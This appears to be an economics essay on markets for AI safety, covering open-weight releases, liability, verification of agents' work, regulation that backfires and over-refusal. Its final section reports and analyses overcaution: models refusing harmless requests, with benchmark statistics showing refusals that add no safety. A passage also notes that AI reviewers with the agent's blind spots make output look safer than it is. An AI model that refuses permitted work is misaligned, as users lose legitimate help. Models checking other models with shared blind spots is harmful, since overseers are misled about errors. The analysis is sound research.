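A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer charge for each use, see what people do with the model or close their accounts. It also can't recall the model, because others keep their copies. In Hua and Spier's equation, the price and the share of harmful users who are caught both fall to zero. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator should allow an irreversible release only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. With the numbers above, $100 of benefit and $240 of harm, it should forbid an untested release.

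The developer could still test the model first by offering it on its own servers, and publish the weights only if the results were good. But this test would probably understate the harm, because people can alter published weights, including to remove safeguards that were in place during the test.

Attackers already use cheap open models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with these open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

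The resold access shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control over who uses a model. A developer may approve a respectable customer whose access then ends up with a criminal. Audits therefore have to examine how an account is used as well as who opened it.

Open models also make auditing by other developers less valuable. Suppose the owner of the harmful account from the first example can switch to a free, slightly worse open model, and using it is worth 50 to the owner and causes 70 of harm. Closing the original account now reduces harm by 30 and the owner loses 10, so society gains 20 instead of 40. A developer that publishes a more capable model therefore weakens the safety measures of every company that still screens its customers. If equally capable open models already exist, publishing another one does little extra harm of this kind.

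But open release has benefits that spread far beyond the developer. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released its LLaMA model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen models by August 2026. In July 2026, a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

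Developers don't publish weights mainly to create these benefits. In Habibi's analysis, a company gives up licence fees in return for outside contributions that improve the model, which it can then use in its own products. This exchange is most attractive to a company that owns many of the products that could use the model, but not most of them. A company with few would rather have the fees, and one that dominates the market gains little from outsiders' work. Habibi also found that a 10-point lead (on a 100-point scale) over the best existing open model made publication 10 to 11 percentage points less likely.

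Commercial motives therefore tend to keep the most advanced models closed, and releasing those models would help attackers most. This coincidence is useful but may not last. A company that has fallen behind may publish a strong model to weaken the leader. Companies also change their release policies. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, while OpenAI added open models to its range and kept its leading ones closed.

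Requiring developers to be more open, as a remedy for too little sharing, can lower welfare. Xu and colleagues model a developer that charges deployers a low fee at first so that they gain experience with its model and stay when a rival arrives. If the law makes the developer disclose everything that would also help deployers adapt the rival's model, they switch anyway. The developer then has no reason to keep its early fee low, and the higher fee can discourage so much early use that welfare falls. The effect can disappear if deployers' experience carries over to the rival's model. The argument is about competition, so it would apply even to a harmless model.

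As with any launch, a developer may withhold weights that would have done outsiders more good than harm, or release weights that do them more harm than good. A rule that treated all open releases alike would be wrong in one of these cases.

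## Whether markets provide too little or too much safety

Liability, prices and release decisions all affect how much a developer spends on making its product safer. Spending is too low if one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm to users or anyone else, and too high if the last dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm. Lost usefulness counts as spending even though no money changes hands, so a safeguard that makes a model refuse a harmless request worth $10 to the user costs society $10.

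This test takes the number of users as given, so it assesses a developer's level of care but not its activity level, and a developer that passes it can still sell too much.

### Safety work that serves every user at once

Monitoring in the coding example cost $5 for each month of use. Other safety work, such as training a model to recognise requests for phishing pages, costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Let x be the amount of such work, K the cost of one unit of it, q the number of uses, and H the expected harm from each use if the developer does no safety work. If the work cuts the harm per use to H/(1 + x), a developer with a paid share of s minimises

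**K·x + s·q·H/(1 + x)**

and therefore chooses x so that

**(1 + x)² = s·q·H/K**

or does nothing if the right-hand side is 1 or less. (The customers' part of s counts only if they can see the safety work and will pay more for it.) With H = 64, q = 25 and K = 16:

| Paid share (s) | Safety work (x) | Cost of the work | Harm per use | Total harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
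| 1/4 | 4 | 64 | 12.8 | 320 | 384 |
| 1 | 9 | 144 | 6.4 | 160 | 304 |
| 4 | 19 | 304 | 3.2 | 80 | 384 |

Full liability gives the lowest total. A developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm does less than half as much safety work, which doubles the harm per use, and one more dollar of safety work would then prevent $4 of harm. If a developer pays s times the harm and does some safety work, the last dollar it spends on that work prevents 1/s dollars of harm. In the bottom row, damages are four times the harm, so the last dollar prevents only 25 cents of harm, and the excess safety work wastes as much as paying for only a quarter of the harm does.

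Developers do more of this kind of safety work on popular products. With 100 uses, a developer that pays for a quarter of the harm chooses an x of 9, the same as a fully liable developer with 25 uses. This is still too little, because the best amount with 100 uses is 19. High prices limit harm by limiting use, but they also weaken the case for safety research, because its cost is spread over fewer uses.

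Splitting the market has a similar effect. Suppose five fully liable developers each serve five of the 25 uses. Each does about 3.5 units of safety work, and the harm per use is 14.3, more than twice the harm with a single fully liable developer. Yet the five together spend 278 on safety, while the single developer would spend 144. Each passes the test for its own customers, but the five would do better if they shared their results.

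### Checking what AI agents have done

Some safety work helps companies that did not pay for it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model verification, the work of checking what AI agents produce. In the model, a company uses an agent for a task whenever the agent costs less than a human worker. The company checks the result only if the check costs less than its verification budget, which depends on how much it would lose from a mistake. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what the paper calls the "runaway risk zone".

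The cost of a check in this model is

**wage × time until mistakes come to light / the checker's experience**

People gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulations, and they gradually lose it. If agents take over half of the routine work and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and checks cost twice as much. A deployer willing to pay $100 for a check would buy one at $60 but not at $120. More of the agent's mistakes then reach other people, even though the agent itself is no more dangerous than before.

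Catalini and colleagues also argue that each company's checking produces tools, legal precedents and knowledge that make checking easier for everyone else. A company increases its effort until

**cost of a little more verification = ϑ × the harm it prevents across the economy**

where ϑ is the fraction of the social cost that the company bears. Society would want ϑ to be 1. At any lower value companies verify too little, and as ϑ approaches zero they stop verifying.

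Catalini and colleagues include strict liability and compulsory insurance among their remedies because both raise ϑ. But making each company pay for its own harm may not raise ϑ all the way to 1. Suppose an auditing tool costs $1 million to build and would prevent $50,000 of harm at each of 100 companies. A company liable for all of its own harm would save only $50,000 by building the tool, even though the tool would prevent $5 million of harm in total. Someone has to sell the tool to all the companies or pay for it on their behalf. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good, and this example supports that proposal better than liability. They do not estimate ϑ, so their argument gives the direction of the error but not its size.

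They also warn that using AI to check AI can make output look safer than it is. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, a human reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves errors in 2% of the work. An AI reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent might catch only 20%, which leaves errors in 8%. A company using either reviewer can truthfully tell customers that it checked everything, but the company using the AI reviewer can charge less.

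### The buyer who sets the price

A developer with market power may choose the wrong level of safety even when only users are at risk and they understand the risk perfectly. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains that a monopolist charging everyone the same price can charge no more than its least eager buyer will pay. The monopolist therefore designs the product to suit that buyer, and the price does not reflect how much the other buyers value quality.

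*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) applies this idea to accidents that injure buyers. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to an occasional user and a heavy user, and serving them costs nothing. The agent sometimes deletes files, with expected losses of $10 for the occasional user and $40 for the heavy user. A safeguard would halve these losses, so it is worth $5 to the occasional user and $20 to the heavy user, or $12.50 on average. It costs $8 per user, so the developer should add it.

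Suppose the agent is worth $100 to the occasional user and $160 to the heavy one, before subtracting losses. To sell to both, the developer can charge at most $90 without the safeguard and $95 with it. The extra $5 does not cover the safeguard's cost of $8 per user, so the developer leaves it out. The developer earns $180, and users and developer together gain $210. With the safeguard, they would have gained $219.

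Now suppose the agent is worth $100 to both users before losses. The heavy user is now the one willing to pay less, $60 without the safeguard and $80 with it. The developer would spend up to $20 per user on a safeguard worth only $12.50 on average. If it cost $15, the developer would add it, and the product would be too safe.

A contract can solve the second problem but not the first. If both users value the agent at $100 and the developer promises to cover any losses, both will pay the full $100. The developer bears $50 in losses, and it will not spend $30 on safeguards that save $25. It earns $150 instead of $130, so it makes the promise voluntarily. But when the heavy user values the agent more, most of the compensation would go to that user, whom the developer would like to charge more. The promise would reduce its profit from $180 to $159, so it disclaims liability. A law requiring compensation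 would then lead it to add the $8 safeguard.

It is unclear which case is more common for AI. Hua and Spier suggest that heavy users of Facebook or Amazon benefit more than light users and also face a greater risk of data leaks. If the same is true of AI agents, developers with market power will protect users too little, even if users know the risks. Harm to people who don't use the agents is a separate problem.

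### What buyers pay for safety

Even without liability, buyers might care enough about strangers to pay more for a product that protects them. The experiments in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) measured something narrower, which was how much people would bid for a label guaranteeing that their own data would not leak. The average bid was close to their expected loss, and people who chose personalised AI bid more than the label was worth to them in money. The researchers note that their label removed all uncertainty, which real certificates may not be able to do.

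*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports how people chose between hypothetical subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether staff would read conversations, whether the company would train on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. They did not differ in how much harm they did to other people.

These experiments suggest that some customers will pay to protect themselves when they can trust the protection. No published study seems to have measured what AI customers would pay to protect strangers. The models here assume that customers would pay nothing, which is probably too low for some business customers and about right for fraudsters.

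### When a safety rule makes a product less safe

When a developer and a deployer both work on a product's safety, each may leave the work to the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a badly placed rule can make this worse.

In their model, the developer first brings the AI to some level of safety and the deployer then adds more. Buyers pay more for a safer product. Suppose each unit of safety adds 4 to revenue, which the two companies have agreed to split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. The deployer gains 2 from each unit, so it adds one unit regardless of what the developer has done, because any further safety would cost it more than 2 per unit. The developer reasons in the same way and also adds one, so the product ends up with a safety level of 2.

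Now a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to have a safety of at least 1.9, which the product already exceeds. The deployer must now reach 1.9 even if the developer has done no safety work. By doing none, the developer saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.2 in revenue.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
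| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Developer must reach 2, deployer 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The deployer accepts this because a profit of 0.19 is better than leaving the market. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping work, while one above 2 raises safety. At 2.5, for example, the developer does about a quarter of a unit of work, just enough to keep the deployer in the market.

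Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire under any revenue split that gives each company a share.

The last row shows a more hopeful result, in which minimum safety standards for both companies raise their profits. Without a rule, each company pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue, so both do less than would be in their own interest. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. Minimum standards make the promises binding. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

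A level of safety that suits both companies can still be too low for society, because their revenue reflects only what buyers will pay. If each unit of safety also reduced harm to other people by 4, the best level for society in this example would be 8, where both companies would just break even.

### When deployers compete on safety

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of rule. In that model, one developer supplies several deployers that compete for customers. A deployer with a safer product has fewer costly accidents, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. Because those customers are a gain to the deployer but not to the industry, deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

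The size of this effect depends on the number of deployers, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A small cut in accident costs is worth more to the deployer that makes it than to the industry as a whole, by a factor of

**(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)**

With five deployers and γ = 0.7, the factor is about 3.2. If each doubling of safety training halves accident costs, these deployers do about 78% more safety training than industry profit would justify.

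Industry profit is the wrong standard for judging whether society gets too much safety. Tsoy also uses a broader measure, market welfare, which adds what consumers gain from the products. By that measure, the same deployers overspend by only about 4%. Two deployers never overspend, and five overspend only if γ is above about 0.59.

Market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to people. An appendix to the paper adds uncompensated harm to consumers, and the same term could represent harm to strangers. In the example with five deployers, the excess safety disappears once the uncompensated harm that training could prevent reaches about 11% of the accident costs that training saves the deployers. Above that level, they provide too little safety. The uncompensated share of harm from AI is probably much larger, so we can conclude little about whether society gets enough safety from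 the finding that competition leads to too much.

The appendix also gives a reason to spend somewhat less on safety training. Some harm may remain however much a company trains its model. Safety training makes the product cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of it and cause more of this remaining harm. A tax on use would address this harm more directly.

The developer's own safety work helps all the deployers, but the developer has to bargain with each of them over the access fee and keeps only part of what the work saves them. Suppose it charges a flat fee that captures half of the savings, and quadrupling its training data only doubles the benefit to deployers. It then does a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. In the example with five deployers, charging by usage instead lowers that share to about a seventh, because usage fees earn the developer less.

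Whether this makes the final product less safe depends on whether deployers do any safety training themselves. If they do, they make up the whole shortfall, but money is wasted because five companies each pay for work the developer could have done once. If they don't, the final product is less safe. When deployers do some of the training, only a subsidy to them raises the final level of safety, because they do less themselves as the developer does more.

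### Why one model backfires and the other does not

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers never leads the developer to do less. Laufer and colleagues get a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their using a simple cost function and leaving out competition and detailed bargaining.

The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split the revenue before either does any work, so a developer that saves the deployer money on meeting the standard gets nothing for it. In Tsoy's model, the companies agree on the fee after the developer has finished its safety work, so a developer whose AI system needs less extra work can charge more.

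Changing only the timing of the negotiation removes the backfire in the earlier example. Suppose the two firms negotiate after the developer has finished its work. The deployer keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a fixed fee that splits the remaining gains equally. The developer again adds one unit of safety, but the deployer now adds two because it keeps the full revenue from each, so the product reaches a safety of 3. If a regulator requires deployers to reach 2.9, the developer still adds one unit, because adding less would raise the deployer's costs and lower the fee.

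AI developers mostly charge by use and can set new prices with each new model, which is closer to the timing in Tsoy's model. But a small deployer that accepts a published price does not bargain, and some partnerships do share revenue under long contracts. A regulator that isn't sure which model applies can set a standard for both the developer and the deployer. That avoids the backfire in Laufer and colleagues' example and never lowers safety in Tsoy's model, unless the standard is so strict that the developer leaves the market.

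Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, but not to catastrophes. The analysis also assumes that more safety training never makes a product less useful, so it does not apply to AI models that refuse too many requests.

### Looking for harm during a race

A developer must know about a harm before it can prevent it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), study a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. If the company devotes a share p to investigation, it discovers the harm with probability p, but its product is less likely to succeed.

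They then let two companies compete for the whole market. Which one wins depends partly on how much each has spent on development and partly on luck. In their numerical example, a product is worth 2.5 to the company if its harm is known when it enters the market and 1 if the harm is unknown.

| | Share each company spends on investigating harm | Chance that someone discovers it |
|---|---|---|
| One company, no rival | 48% | 48% |
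| Two companies, luck matters little (0.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Two companies, luck matters more (1.0) | 18% | 33% |
| Two companies, luck matters a lot (2.0) | 31% | 52% |

The numbers in brackets are the standard deviation of the luck term, on a scale where a company's entire resources equal 1. Each competitor always investigates less than a company without rivals would, because investigating makes it more likely to lose to its rival. But two companies have two chances to discover the harm, so competition can still produce more knowledge in total. The total can even be more than is best for society, since both companies may spend resources discovering the same thing.

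If the AI company with the most computing power and the best staff nearly always has the best model, luck matters little and competition could drive research on harms close to zero. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team. This fits the economic model but does not prove that competition was the cause. They also cite a 2024 finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. That figure is less worrying if most of those companies build on models that a larger developer has already tested.

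The example also assumes that a company gains by revealing the harm. This can happen if the regulator would otherwise ban a product whose risks are unknown. If the regulator would allow the product, discovering a harm only exposes the company to fines, so the company does no research, whether or not it has rivals. Requiring the company to show what harm the product does before selling it can lead it to spend too much on safety research instead of too little, because its whole profit then depends on the result.

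### When liability costs more than the harm

Developers can also face costs that are larger than the harm they do. Courts may impose such costs deliberately, to make up for harms that go unpaid, but the costs can also arise by accident. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how this happened to the chemical company DuPont, which sold a raw material in the 1980s to Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients began suing DuPont, which could still pay. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars of revenue it had earned from the implants.

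Many suppliers of materials for permanent implants left the market. In the five years after Vitek's bankruptcy, new implant patents fell substantially compared with patents for other medical devices, apparently because device makers expected a shortage of materials. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

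In this case, excessive liability led to fewer suppliers and fewer new products, not to extremely safe materials. The closest counterpart in AI may be a small company or volunteer group that supplies a dataset or software tool to a large developer and could not afford the legal costs of a lawsuit, even if it won.

More moderate liability seems to have the opposite effect. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984, in which companies with higher liability costs did more research, except where those costs were very high. In earlier work, they found that patents for medical devices fell by 15% when American states capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were probably less interested in buying safer equipment.

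They explain this with a simple formula. A company's effort to develop a new technology equals

**extra profit + (old risk − new risk) × liability cost per injury**

Suppose the current product injures one user in 100 and a new one would injure one in 500. If each injury costs the company $10,000, the new product saves it $80 per user, so higher liability makes the new product more attractive. If the injury rates were reversed, the new product would cost the company $80 more per user, and liability would discourage it. Whether liability slows innovation therefore depends on whether new products are safer than the ones they replace. This will vary among AI products, since a self-driving car replaces a human driver who also causes accidents, while a voice-cloning tool replaces very little.

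Liability can also produce too much safety. Hay and Spier's residual liability can lead solvent users to buy overly safe products when insolvent users are in the same market, and fully liable developers may close too many accounts. Both outcomes require developers to pay for most of the harm, but they probably pay for much less of it now.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A developer that pays for only a little of the harm can still be too cautious if it also collects only a little of the benefit. As with launches, the result depends on how the two shares compare. Developers that capture 3% of the benefit will refuse too readily if they expect to pay for more than 3% of the harm.

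Suppose 1,000 requests a day look suspicious. Ten come from criminals using stolen access, who pay nothing and would each do 500 in harm. The other 990 come from honest users, who pay 1 for an answer worth 10 to them. Answering a request costs the developer nothing. The developer can answer everything, refuse everything, or spend 1,500 a day on a filter that stops all ten criminals and only 40 honest users.

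| | Answer everything | Refuse everything | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 4,900 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Profit, developer pays 1/10 of the harm | 490 | 0 | −550 |
| Profit, developer pays 1/4 | −260 | 0 | −550 |
| Profit, developer pays all | −4,010 | 0 | −550 |

The filter is clearly best for society, but the developer never buys it. When the developer pays for a low share of the harm, it answers everything. When that share rises to a quarter, it refuses everything, which is even worse for society. The product goes from too little safety to too much without ever distinguishing well between the two kinds of user. If the developer earned 3 per answer instead of 1, full liability would lead it to buy the filter. Liability therefore works better when developers collect a reasonable part of their product's value, and support for research on better filters would help with the other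 products.

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Current models do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, one of the first such benchmarks, and between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

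A separate filter makes some of these decisions. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, a filter run by Anthropic blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the filter caused almost three quarters of the over-refusals. This matters economically because a company can adjust a filter much more quickly than it can retrain a model.

Developers differ widely in how often their models refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in groups of three that set the same task with different targets. In one group, the task was to design a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on an American list of dangerous agents. The models' refusal rates ranged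 from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at judging risk. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well it separated high-risk prompts from benign ones, so a model that refused 95% of both would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score but ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It refused more harmless prompts but was no better at detecting high-risk ones, so the extra refusals added no safety on this test. In an automated research process, one refusal can also stop every later step, so the user may lose much more than a single answer.

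These figures do not show that the whole market is too cautious. The researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal. The benchmarks also do not measure the value of the answers users lost or the harm refusals prevented. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 would help someone do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10,000 per request, and refusing all of them would be right unless the average answer was worth more than that. If the true rate were one in 100 million, the expected harm would be $10, and the same refusals would be a serious waste. Even the high-risk prompts may have good uses, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote.

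Competition probably reduces needless refusals more readily than it reduces harm to strangers. Weidener and colleagues note that developers openly compete to reduce such refusals. A user notices a refusal at once and can try another company's model, but a fraud victim can't avoid the harm by switching models.
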